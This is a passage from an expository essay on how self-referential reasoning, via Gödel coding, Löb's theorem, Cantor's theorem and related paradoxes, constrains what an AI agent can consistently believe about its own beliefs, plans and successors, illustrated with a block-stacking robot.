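# How AI agents can reason about all their own beliefs, plans and successors without contradiction

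## What is an agent doing when it reasons about all its beliefs, plans or successors?

An artificial agent that reasons about a world containing itself finds that some of what it needs to know concerns its own beliefs, its future actions, and the later systems it will build or become. This self-reference is a subject where logic, decision theory and AI safety meet, and the logical problem it raises is old. Greek philosophers already knew the puzzle of the sentence "This sentence is not true", and in 1902 Bertrand Russell used a related contradiction to show that the logician Gottlob Frege's foundation for mathematics was inconsistent. In both cases, a statement or definition applies to a collection that includes the statement or the thing defined. An agent that reasons about all its beliefs, plans or successors faces versions of this problem, which can lead it to a false proof that an action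 is safe or to unjustified trust in a successor.

In this literature, an agent is any system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions based on them. *Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander, 2005) uses a standard AI example, a robot that stacks blocks. Its beliefs are sentences in a formal language, such as "the black box is on the floor". The robot has a self-model if part of its model of the world represents its own beliefs, reasoning, choices or code.

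Suppose the robot has never looked at the white block and wants to record the fact that "None of my beliefs concerns the white block." This would be useful because it is a reason to go and look. But storing the sentence makes it false, because the robot then has a belief that concerns the white block, namely the sentence itself.

A robot might study its own decision procedure and conclude something about all its plans, such as "Whatever I choose will be safe." Suppose the procedure skips the collision check whenever the robot already believes its choice is safe. If the robot accepts the claim, it will then make choices without checking them for collisions. The claim covers those choices too, so whether it is true depends partly on whether the robot accepts it.

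Finally, the robot may be about to install a new version of its software and want to be sure that "every successor I approve will keep my goals". (A successor is a later version of an agent, or a new agent that it builds.) A capable successor will approve successors of its own, perhaps with the same approval code. So the claim covers a near copy of the robot, and to judge that copy, the robot has to evaluate its own method for approving successors.

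Words such as "all", "none", "every" and "some" are quantifiers, and the collection they range over in a statement is the domain of quantification. In each of the three claims, the domain includes either the claim itself or a reasoner of the kind that made it. Bolander gives a short argument that this is hard to avoid. Suppose that sentences in the agent's model can refer to every sentence in the model, as they must if the agent can have beliefs about each of its beliefs. If one sentence refers to everything that sentences in the model can refer to, then it also refers to itself.

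Any real machine is part of the environment it acts on, so it has to reason about itself. Much of the standard theory of rational choice instead describes agents that never need a self-model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy, like a real machine, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, is made of the same kind of parts, and can alter those parts, so the facts she has to reason about include facts about herself.

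### How a sentence or a program can refer to itself

To study such an agent precisely, logicians usually model its beliefs as the theorems of a formal theory. A formal theory has axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check, and its theorems are the sentences it proves, meaning those that can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps. This model is an idealisation because it assumes the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano Arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction.

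A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. Similarly, a test is sound if everything that passes it has the required property.

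Arithmetic looks like an unlikely place for self-reference, since its sentences are about numbers. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by giving every sentence a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one version. Each symbol gets a number: 0 gets 1, the successor mark ′ (which turns 0 into 0′, the numeral for one) gets 2, and the equals sign gets 5. The expression "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, use its members as powers of the successive primes 2, 3, 5 and so on:

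2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430

A machine can also recover an expression from its number, because every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 are the codes for 0 and ′, so the expression is 0′.

Proofs are sequences of sentences, so they get numbers too, and a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), can express that x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y. "There is some x such that Prf(x, y)" then means that the sentence with code y is provable. Programs are also finite strings of symbols, so the same method turns them into numbers that other programs can take as input.

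The next step is the diagonal lemma. Write ⌜D⌝ for the code of a sentence D, and let T be a theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. For every formula A(x) with one blank x, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is equivalent to the statement that D's own code has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives a proof that readers can follow without symbols. Filling the blank in a formula with a number is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can describe it. Let B(x) be the formula "take the formula with code x, fill its blank with the number x, and the result has property A". This formula has its own code, k. Filling its blank with k gives the sentence B(k), which means that if you take formula number k and fill its blank with k, the result has property A. Formula number k is B(x), so that result is B(k) itself.

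*Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* shows that the same trick works in English. If you take the phrase "the result of substituting x for 'x' in x has property P" and substitute the phrase's own quotation for x, you get a sentence about itself.

For example, let A(x) be "x is even". The lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "my code number is even". In the coding above, every expression's code has a factor of 2, so the sentence is true, and T can prove it by simple arithmetic. Replacing "even" with "odd" gives a false sentence that T can refute, and neither sentence leads to a paradox.

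Programs have a counterpart, the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. If R is any program with two inputs, there is a program S with one input such that, for every x, running S on x gives the same result as running R on x and the code of S:

S(x) = R(x, ⌜S⌝).

So a programmer may always write "let c be my own source code" as a line in a program, and some program will do what that line requires. If R adds x to the length of its second input, then S adds x to the length of its own source. The best-known examples are quines, programs that print themselves. This one is in Python:

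`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

Quining works like the English sentence above, by inserting a template into itself. Demski and Garrabrant use it in a model where an agent and its universe are two programs that refer to each other's code.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

With coding in place, a theory T can express claims about its own reliability. We write □φ for "φ is provable in T" and ⊥ for a falsehood such as "0 = 1". Then ¬□⊥ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

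The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns what can be derived in one particular system, and that mathematicians can often establish a theory's consistency by other means. A proof from inside the theory would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem shows only that T, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who is convinced that T is sound can add "T is consistent" as a new axiom and get a stronger theory, which is also sound. But the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either, and the same is true each time such an axiom is added.

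The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent and wrong. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the sentence "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that sentence as an axiom produces another consistent theory. An agent that believed this new theory would never contradict itself, but it would be mistaken about arithmetic.

Löb's theorem is more general, and it bears more directly on self-trust. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the sentence equivalent to its own provability, roughly "this sentence is provable", can be proved. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can. He also proved the much broader result that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ.

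The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold in Peano Arithmetic and in stronger theories:

- P1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- P2. T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is finite, so T can check it. P2 holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ. P3 comes from carrying out the argument for P1 inside T. Checking P3 in full takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, whose proof the steps below follow.

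Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". T proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, which is P3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
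8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ. The proof first uses the assumption at line 8 and reaches the conclusion four steps later. Gödel's second theorem follows, because a proof of ¬□⊥ is also a proof of □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem a theory that proves □⊥ → ⊥ also proves ⊥.

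Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves, where the principle adds nothing. A theory that proved the principle for every φ would prove every φ, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to rely on its own proofs and gives it the seemingly trivial axiom "if I can prove that the valve is shut, then the valve is shut". If "I" refers to the robot's theory with the new axiom included, so that the axiom also covers proofs that use it, the twelve steps go through and the robot can prove that the valve is shut without any sensor reading. If "I" refers to the theory before the axiom was added, this problem doesn't arise, and the axiom is true as long as the old theory was sound.

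A proof-based agent would ideally use the same principle to judge a successor that reasons as it does, and researchers call the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of such agents, published a technical note by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why so many of its papers cite Löb's 1955 theorem. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they cite it because it shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

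### Where the trouble comes from

Self-reference alone does not cause paradox. The sentence that says its own code number is even is true, the Python program prints itself and stops, and Henkin's sentence is a theorem. "This sentence contains four words" is false. According to Bolander, self-reference leads to paradox only if it involves negation or something equivalent to it. Löb's ψ contains no "not", but in classical logic "if □ψ then φ" is equivalent to "either not □ψ, or φ", which contains a negation.

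Banning self-reference may not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes Stephen Yablo's puzzle, an endless series of sentences that each read "All the later sentences are untrue." If any one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue, including the next. But the next would also be true, because everything after it is untrue. So none of them is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true. No sentence in the series refers to itself or to anything that refers back to it, though philosophers disagree about whether some subtler self-reference is involved. A line of successors in which each makes claims about all the later ones has the same structure.

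There are three main explanations of what fails when a claim about "all" of something goes wrong, and they call for different repairs.

**The collection may be too large to represent.** Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members. Suppose each member x is paired with a subset f(x), and let C be the subset of all members x that do not belong to f(x). If C were paired with some member c, then c would belong to C exactly when it did not, which is impossible. So the pairing leaves out C. The block-stacking robot can give a code number to every sentence in its language, but by Cantor's theorem it cannot give one to every set of sentences. It therefore cannot give one to every state of belief a reasoner might be in.

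**The predicate may be impossible to define or to decide**, even when the collection it applies to is manageable. Every sentence φ of arithmetic has a code ⌜φ⌝, yet Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ. If it did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), which contradicts True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. The knower paradox derives a similar contradiction for knowledge from weaker assumptions.

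Other predicates are easy to define but impossible to decide. Alan Turing's halting problem is to write a program H that determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The recursion theorem lets us write a program that obtains its own code, runs H on it, and does the opposite of what H returns, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and looping if it is "stops". So H is wrong about at least one program. A method can still work on many programs and return "unknown" on the rest.

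**A prediction may change what it predicts.** Suppose a robot at a fork in a corridor reads a forecast of its turn on a screen, then takes the other branch. Neither possible forecast can be right, even though "the robot turned left" is a clear predicate, because the robot's behaviour depends on what the screen shows. An onlooker who sees the screen and keeps quiet can still predict the turn perfectly. If the robot instead took the branch shown on the screen, either forecast would be right. A forecast that remains correct after its subject has reacted to it is a fixed point, and how many fixed points exist, if any, depends on how the subject reacts. An agent that predicts its own choice is in the robot's position, because it can react to the forecast it makes.

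## Which collections of beliefs and plans can an agent quantify over?

A robot's claim about "all my beliefs" or "all my plans" needs a collection to cover, called its domain. A domain is definite if there is a settled fact about what belongs to it, so that a claim about all its members is either true or false. A domain is listable if some program eventually prints every member and nothing else, even if the program never finishes. A domain can have one of these properties without the other. The robot needs a definite domain to make a claim, and a listable one to go through the members and check them.

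### Sentences, programs and plans

The block-stacking robot stores its beliefs as sentences over a finite alphabet, so each belief is a finite string. A program can list every possible sentence by printing the strings of length one, then length two, and so on, skipping ungrammatical ones. The same procedure lists all programs, and therefore all possible successors, since a successor's software is a program. These domains are definite, and they are countable, which means their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. "None of my beliefs concerns the white block" becomes false when the robot stores it, but it was always clear which strings it covered. The restrictions that logicians put on belief predicates limit what the robot can say about its sentences, but they don't change the set of sentences it can quantify over.

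Plans are just as manageable when the numbers of observations, actions and steps are finite. Suppose the robot can make two observations ("clear" and "blocked") and take three actions (left, right and wait). A one-step policy picks one action for each observation, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 such policies. If the robot acts for ten steps and can use its whole record of observations, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories and 3²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 977 digits. A program could list them all in principle, but no computer would ever finish.

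Without a time limit there are infinitely many histories. Each one is still a finite string, so a program can list them as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and a policy becomes an endless row of actions, one for each history. Suppose someone offers a numbered list of all such policies that begins like this:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | left | left | wait |
| Policy 2 | wait | right | left |
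| Policy 3 | right | wait | wait |

The diagonal of the table is left, right, wait. Replacing left with right, right with wait, and wait with left gives right, wait, left, which is the start of a new policy D. D differs from policy 1 on h₁, from policy 2 on h₂, and from policy 3 on h₃. Continuing this way forever makes D differ from policy n on history hₙ for every n, so D is not on the list. The same construction works for any list, so the policies are uncountable. Since programs are countable, most policies have no program that computes them.

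A real robot can only run programs, so it might restrict its attention to the computable policies that always return an action. There are only countably many of these. Even so, no program can list exactly these policies. Suppose a program E did, by printing for each n the code of the nth one. Then the following recipe computes D:

1. Given a history, find its number n.
2. Run E until it prints the nth policy.
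3. Run that policy on the history, and wait for its action.
4. Return the next action in the cycle left, right, wait.

Step 3 always finishes, because everything E prints is a policy that always returns an action. So D is a computable policy that always returns an action, and E must print it, say as number k. But D differs from policy k on the history numbered k, so it differs from itself, which is impossible.

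This argument doesn't rule out a list of all programs, because some programs on that list run for ever on some histories. If we build D from the full list, then D is itself on the list, at some number k. Given the history numbered k, D runs D on that same history, which runs D again, and no action ever comes out. There is no contradiction, because D is a program that sometimes fails to act and the list includes such programs.

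The computable policies that always act still form a definite domain. "This program returns an action for every history" is a statement of arithmetic about the program's code, so the robot can state that all such policies have some property, and sometimes prove it. But it cannot check them one by one. It can list some of them, such as the programs that can be proved in Peano Arithmetic to always return an action. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, applying the recipe to that list gives a computable policy that always acts but is not on the list. The same construction makes it hard to find a class of policies that contains the best responses to its own members.

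### Belief states as sets of worlds

Economists and philosophers often describe a belief state as the set of possible worlds that the believer has not ruled out. With three worlds there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such sets, counting the empty one. If the robot is part of the world, each possible world includes just one belief state for the robot, so three worlds can include at most three of the eight. Adding worlds leaves out even more belief states, since eight worlds have 256 sets. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite collection of worlds also has more sets than worlds.

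Cantor's proof also identifies a particular belief state that the robot has in no world. Suppose the robot's belief is {1, 2} in world 1, {3} in world 2 and {1, 3} in world 3. The robot has ruled out the world it is in only in world 2, so "I have ruled out the actual world" corresponds to the set {2}, which is not the robot's belief in any of the three worlds. Cantor's argument shows that, however we assign the beliefs, there is no world in which the robot's belief is exactly the set of worlds where it has ruled out the actual one.

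The word "exactly" matters here because the robot can believe that it has ruled out the actual world as a consequence of a more specific belief. If its beliefs are instead {1} in world 1, {3} in world 2 and {2} in world 3, then it has ruled out the actual world in worlds 2 and 3. In each of those two worlds, the only world it considers possible is also one in which it is mistaken, so its belief implies that it has ruled out the actual world.

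### Three paradoxes about propositions

This also matters for a robot whose beliefs are sentences, because people who ask what a robot believes usually mean the content of its sentences, which could be the same in English and in French. Philosophers call such a content a proposition. *Russell, His Paradoxes, and Cantor's Theorem* (Klement 2010) traces a family of paradoxes about classes, properties and propositions back to Cantor's theorem. The paradoxes about propositions arise from very ordinary assumptions.

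Russell found the first of these paradoxes in 1902, and John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958. Russell thought of a proposition as a structured object with things in the world as its parts. In the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell’s Paradox*, the proposition that John Lennon was a member of the Beatles contains Lennon himself, and putting Paul McCartney in his place gives a different proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* sets out the commitments that lead to the contradiction, which come to this:

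- Every property of propositions determines a class, the class of propositions that have the property.
- For every class of propositions there is a proposition that all its members are true, and different classes give different propositions.
- For any proposition and any class of propositions, the proposition either belongs to the class or does not.

The second premise implies that there are at least as many propositions as classes of propositions, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. We can also derive a contradiction directly. Some of these propositions belong to the class they are about, such as the proposition that all propositions are true, while others do not, such as the one about the empty class. Let w be the class of those that do not belong to the class they are about, and let r be the proposition that every member of w is true. If r belongs to w, then r does not belong to the class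 it is about, which is w. If r does not belong to w, then r does not belong to the class it is about, so it belongs to w.

Each way of avoiding the contradiction has a drawback. Giving up classes is not enough, since Russell found that the contradiction returns when properties replace them. Counting logically equivalent propositions as one means that different classes no longer have to give different propositions, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who believes p would then also believe every convoluted equivalent of p. An idealised agent that believes all the consequences of its beliefs can accept this, but a real agent with limited time cannot. Russell's own answer, the ramified theory of types, sorts propositions into orders. A proposition about all propositions of one order belongs to a higher order, so no proposition can be about all propositions.

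The philosopher Arthur Prior published a different puzzle in 1961, one that needs no classes at all. Suppose that at midnight the robot writes a single line in its log: "Everything I write at midnight is false." Let Qp mean that the robot writes at midnight that p, and let λ stand for ∀p(Qp → ¬p), which is what the line appears to express. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, show that Prior needs just two premises. One is ordinary propositional logic, and the other is universal instantiation, the rule that what holds for every p holds for any particular sentence put in place of p. They give

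Qλ → ∃p(Qp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p).

To see why, suppose that the robot writes λ. If λ were true, everything the robot writes would be false, including λ. So λ is false, and the robot has written something false. But then not everything it writes is false, so it has also written something true. We seem to have proved by logic alone that the robot wrote at least two things, although its log has only one line.

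Prior replied that the line in the log expresses nothing, whatever it looks like. Bacon and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any reading of Q, including "it seems that the robot writes that p". Prior would then have to deny that it even seems that the robot wrote λ, which is much harder to accept. They explore giving up universal instantiation instead. The robot can then write that everything it writes is false without there being anything that it writes. This is a considerable loss, because we could no longer infer from "I am thinking that snow is white" that there is something I am thinking. They allow that we may eventually have to accept Prior's result grudgingly. Timothy Williamson, who defends a logic with unrestricted universal instantiation, admits in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano* that such results are derivable in systems of the kind he favours.

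David Kaplan's paradox, published in 1995, challenges the view that propositions are sets of worlds. It combines that view with the premise that for every proposition there is a possible world in which the robot, at a given moment, is thinking only that proposition. Each proposition then needs a different world, so there must be at least as many worlds as sets of worlds, which Cantor's theorem rules out. In the three-world example there are eight propositions, and at most three of them can each be the robot's only thought in some world. Anyone who keeps the view that propositions are sets of worlds has to accept that some propositions can never be an agent's only thought. This is not very surprising for a robot that thinks in sentences, because in an infinite collection of worlds most sets have no sentence that expresses them.

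### Beliefs about another player's beliefs

Game theorists need to model beliefs about beliefs, because whether Ann's move is sensible depends on what she expects Bob to do, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her. Ideally, a single model would contain every belief Ann and Bob could have about each other. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) shows that no such model exists for a natural choice of language.

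In their models each player has a set of states. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and Bob does the same with hers. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in all of his states that she considers possible. She assumes the statement if it is true in those states and no others, so an assumption is her strongest belief about Bob, the one that implies all the others. If she considers just two of Bob's states possible, she assumes the statement that is true in those two and no others, and believes every statement about him that is true in both.

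The impossible situation is that

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Brandenburger and Keisler make "Bob's assumption is wrong" precise as the condition that Bob has ruled out the state Ann is actually in. For a state x of Ann, let D(x) mean that Bob rules out x in every state of his that Ann considers possible when she is in x. Suppose that in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, Bob considers possible exactly those states of Ann that satisfy D.

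Suppose D(x) is true. Ann considers at least one state of Bob possible; call it y. By D(x), y rules out x. But y marks as possible every state that satisfies D, including x, so y does not rule out x. If D(x) is false, then some state y that x considers possible does not rule out x. But y marks as possible only states that satisfy D, so D(x) is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no state of Ann can have this belief.

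Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if each player can assume any statement in that language about the other player that is true of at least one of the other's states. Their main theorem is that no model is complete for its own first-order language. That language has "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", and symbols for which of the other's states a player considers possible in a given state. In every model, some player cannot assume one of six short statements, even though it is true of at least one of the other's states. The six include "Bob rules out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing".

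Cantor's theorem would not have been enough to prove this. A first-order language with a countable vocabulary can define only countably many sets of states, so even an infinite model with countably many states has enough of them to go round. The contradiction comes from what the language can express. Brandenburger and Keisler also show which changes make it go away:

- If each player only has to be able to believe every statement, instead of assuming it, suitable models exist for every language.
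- If only one of the players has to be able to assume everything about the other, suitable models exist too.
- If the language has no negation, but keeps "and", "or", the quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes", complete models exist, and some of them are countable.

In the models without negation, the players cannot express D, but they can express its opposite, that Ann considers possible some state of Bob in which he considers her state possible. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) states a version of the impossibility theorem for a chain of more than two agents.

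The theorem also matters for two robots that model each other. If a designer can describe both robots in first-order logic, and the robots can use the same language, then one robot can consider some descriptions of the other that it can never adopt as its whole opinion. It can still believe any description that is true of some state, provided its designer chooses the model well.

### Why probabilities fit and knowledge does not

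By then, economists had been working for years with models meant to contain all possible beliefs about beliefs. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed one for probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob are uncertain about a coin. Ann's first-order belief is a probability for heads, say 0.7. Her second-order belief is a probability distribution over combinations of the coin's side and Bob's first-order belief, and her third-order belief also covers his second-order belief. A type describes a player's beliefs at every level of this hierarchy.

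John Harsanyi gave a shorter description, in which a type is a probability distribution over the state of the coin and everybody's types. *Data as Commodity* (2025) notes that this definition is circular, and that the resulting universal space is the correct general answer but useless for computation. The second level of beliefs is already a space of distributions over a continuum, and the third is a space of distributions over that space.

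A type space is universal if every other type space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the players' beliefs. Mertens and Zamir proved that one exists under the topological assumptions that the spaces are compact and the functions continuous. Heifetz and Samet (1998) removed these assumptions in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*. Mertens and Zamir had used every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, meaning one whose higher levels agree with its lower ones. Without topology, some coherent hierarchies do not describe any type, so Heifetz and Samet used only those that describe a type in some type space and showed that these form a universal space.

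Cantor's theorem allows there to be as many types as probability distributions over types, because a distribution assigns numbers only to a restricted family of sets of types, the measurable sets. In the coin example, there are as many types as real numbers, and equally many probability distributions over them, because the values on a countable family of events determine each distribution completely. The collection of all sets of types is larger, but no player needs a belief about every set in it.

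For knowledge, however, Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and at least two states of nature. In these models a player either knows an event or does not, with no degrees in between. Heifetz and Samet attribute the difference to continuity.

Suppose the robot is certain that a parcel will arrive some day. If its beliefs are probabilities, the probability that the parcel arrives within n days must approach 1 as n grows. Its beliefs about these finite deadlines determine its belief about whether the parcel will ever arrive. With knowledge, they may not: the robot may not know, for any n, that the parcel will arrive within n days, and it could still either know or not know that the parcel will arrive eventually.

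With two players, this kind of gap keeps recurring. Heifetz and Samet's construction describes two drinkers and a coin toss. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed, one who is sober at stage 1 knows whether the other was sober at stage 0, and so on. By the first stage after all the finite ones, each player has been drunk continuously since some finite stage. A player who is sober at this new stage knows whether the other's continuous spell began at an even or an odd stage. The players can't work this out from what they knew at earlier stages, because each must always allow that the other's spell began later. Each can then be uncertain whether the other has this new knowledge, and the stages continue through all the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. Any proposed universal space stops at some ordinal, and there is always a knowledge space that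 goes further.

The difficulty disappears if we fix a stopping point in advance. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Hierarchies of knowledge*, construct a canonical space for each ordinal we could stop at. Probabilities without the continuity condition behave in the same way. Brandenburger and Keisler cite a result of Martin Meier that a largest model of such beliefs exists if there is a limit on which events count, but not if every set has to count as an event. So "all possible beliefs about beliefs" is a definite domain if we either require continuity, so that the finite levels settle everything above them, or limit the events that beliefs can be about. A robot with finite sentences already has a limit of the second kind, but it can't express some of the distinctions in the larger models.

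### Can a claim be about absolutely everything?

Some philosophers conclude from these results that no claim can cover absolutely everything, while others think the fault lies elsewhere. Russell traced the paradoxes to a vicious circle. His rule, shared with Henri Poincaré, was that nothing that involves all of a collection can be a member of that collection. The rule bans impredicative definitions, which pick out a thing by referring to a collection that contains it. Some of these definitions certainly lead to contradictions. Berry's paradox, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, involves trying to define a number as the least one that no description of under 100 symbols refers to, when that definition itself takes only 93 symbols.

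Other definitions that refer to a group containing the thing defined are harmless, as Frank Ramsey objected in 1925. For example, we can pick out a man as the tallest in a group even though he belongs to it. Gödel argued in 1944 that Russell's rule against such definitions makes sense for objects that we create by defining them, since a definition cannot rely on something that does not exist until the definition is complete. He thought the rule made much less sense for objects that exist independently of their definitions. A robot's self-model includes both kinds of object. The sentences already in its memory exist whatever it says about them, so a claim about all of them is harmless. A claim about all the beliefs it will have once it has accepted the claim is closer to the circularity that worried Russell, because those beliefs depend partly on the claim itself.

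Michael Dummett proposed a less sweeping diagnosis. He called a concept indefinitely extensible if we can use any definite collection of things that fall under it to describe another such thing outside the collection. His main example is "set". Given any definite collection of sets, the set of those that are not members of themselves cannot be in the collection. Dummett thought that claims about all sets do not follow classical logic, so we cannot assume that each is either true or false, but he did not say that they are meaningless.

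On the ordinary view of arithmetic, the computable policies that always act form a definite collection, because membership depends only on what a program does for each history. No program can list them all, since any list it produces can be used to construct another such policy that the list omits. But this by itself is no reason to think that the collection has no settled boundary.

Kit Fine gave Dummett's idea a sharper form in 2006. If the additional set was there all along, then the earlier use of "everything" left it out, and someone could ask why we don't use the word for all objects from the beginning. Fine answers that we extend the range of "everything" by reinterpreting the quantifier, which brings new objects into its range, and not by lifting a restriction. He claims that however we understand "everything", it is possible to understand it more broadly. "Possible" here refers to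 how we could interpret our words, not how the physical world could have been.

Williamson defended quantification over absolutely everything in his 2003 paper *Everything*. He argues in part that opponents cannot state their view without refuting it. If "everything" in the claim "Nobody can quantify over everything" is restricted to some domain, the claim is false, because the speaker has just quantified over all of that domain. If it is unrestricted, the speaker has done what the claim says nobody can do. Williamson blames the paradoxes on the assumption that every predicate corresponds to an object, rather than on unrestricted quantification. He uses higher-order logic, in which we can generalise over predicates without treating them as further things in the domain. A drawback is that Prior's theorem is provable in this logic.

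I find Williamson's charge convincing against the blunt statement and much less so against Fine's.

 

Fine talks about what is possible for any given interpretation and never claims to describe all interpretations at once, although his critics can fairly ask what kind of possibility he means. Instead of stating a thesis, an opponent of absolute generality can also offer a procedure that takes any named domain and produces something outside it. The construction of policy D is such a procedure, and following it does not require any statement about all domains.

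An agent can say most of what it needs to say about itself without settling this dispute, because its stored beliefs, programs and possible successors are finite strings, and both sides accept claims about all of them. The dispute matters when the domain is open-ended, as in "every concept I could ever come to use". The robot will still write down any new concept as a finite string, but there is no obvious limit to what those strings could mean.

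| Category | Is it a definite domain? | Can a program list it? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of a fixed language | Yes | Yes | Nothing about the domain, though some predicates of sentences, such as truth, are not definable |
| Programs, including successors | Yes | Yes | No program decides in every case whether a program stops |
| Policies with finitely many histories and actions | Yes | Yes | The list may be far too long to use |
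| All policies over unlimited histories | Yes, in standard set theory | No | They are uncountable, and most have no program |
| Computable policies that always act | Yes | No | Any program that lists only such policies misses one |
| Belief states as arbitrary sets of worlds | Yes for a fixed set of worlds | Only if there are finitely many worlds | The worlds cannot contain a believer in every such state |
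| Propositions | Disputed | Depends on what propositions are | The paradoxes of Russell and Myhill, Prior, and Kaplan |
| Assumptions about another player, in first-order logic | Yes within a given model | Depends on the model | Every model leaves out some possible assumption |
| Probabilistic beliefs about beliefs | Yes, in a universal type space | No | They are uncountable, and the space is useless for computation |
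| Knowledge about knowledge, with no limit on levels | No universal space exists | No | New distinctions appear at every stage |
| Absolutely everything | Disputed | No | Either some domain can always grow, or predicates do not all correspond to objects |

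## How can an agent reason about all its own beliefs without contradiction?

The block-stacking robot's beliefs are finite strings that a program can list, so "all my beliefs" refers to a well-defined collection. The contradictions come from the principles the robot uses to reason about that collection, such as "what I know is true". Several sets of these principles look harmless but are inconsistent, and logicians have tried to find out how much of each set an agent can keep without contradiction.

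### A robot that records its own ignorance

In an example from *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003), a robot knows that the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black one, and the white block is on the floor. Someone adds a striped block without telling the robot, then asks it to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is. To recognize that it needs to ask, it has to search its beliefs, find none about a striped block, and record that it has none.

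Most logics of knowledge would express the record with a modal operator, a symbol K that turns a sentence φ into the sentence "the robot knows that φ". This works for "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block", and also for claims about all blocks, since an operator can be combined with quantifiers over objects. *Quantification In Autoepistemic Logic* (Konolige, 1991) compares several ways of interpreting such quantifiers in a modal logic of self-knowledge. But to record that it knows nothing about the striped block, the robot has to quantify over its beliefs. The operator doesn't allow this, because it has to be followed by a sentence, and a variable in first-order logic stands for an object. "Some of my beliefs are false" and "Bill knows everything Sue knows" raise the same problem. Bolander acknowledges that a higher-order modal logic might solve it, but he does not pursue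 the idea.

A belief predicate solves the problem. K(x) is a formula that is true of the code of each sentence the robot knows. Codes are numbers, so x can be an ordinary variable. We can still write Kφ as shorthand for K(⌜φ⌝).

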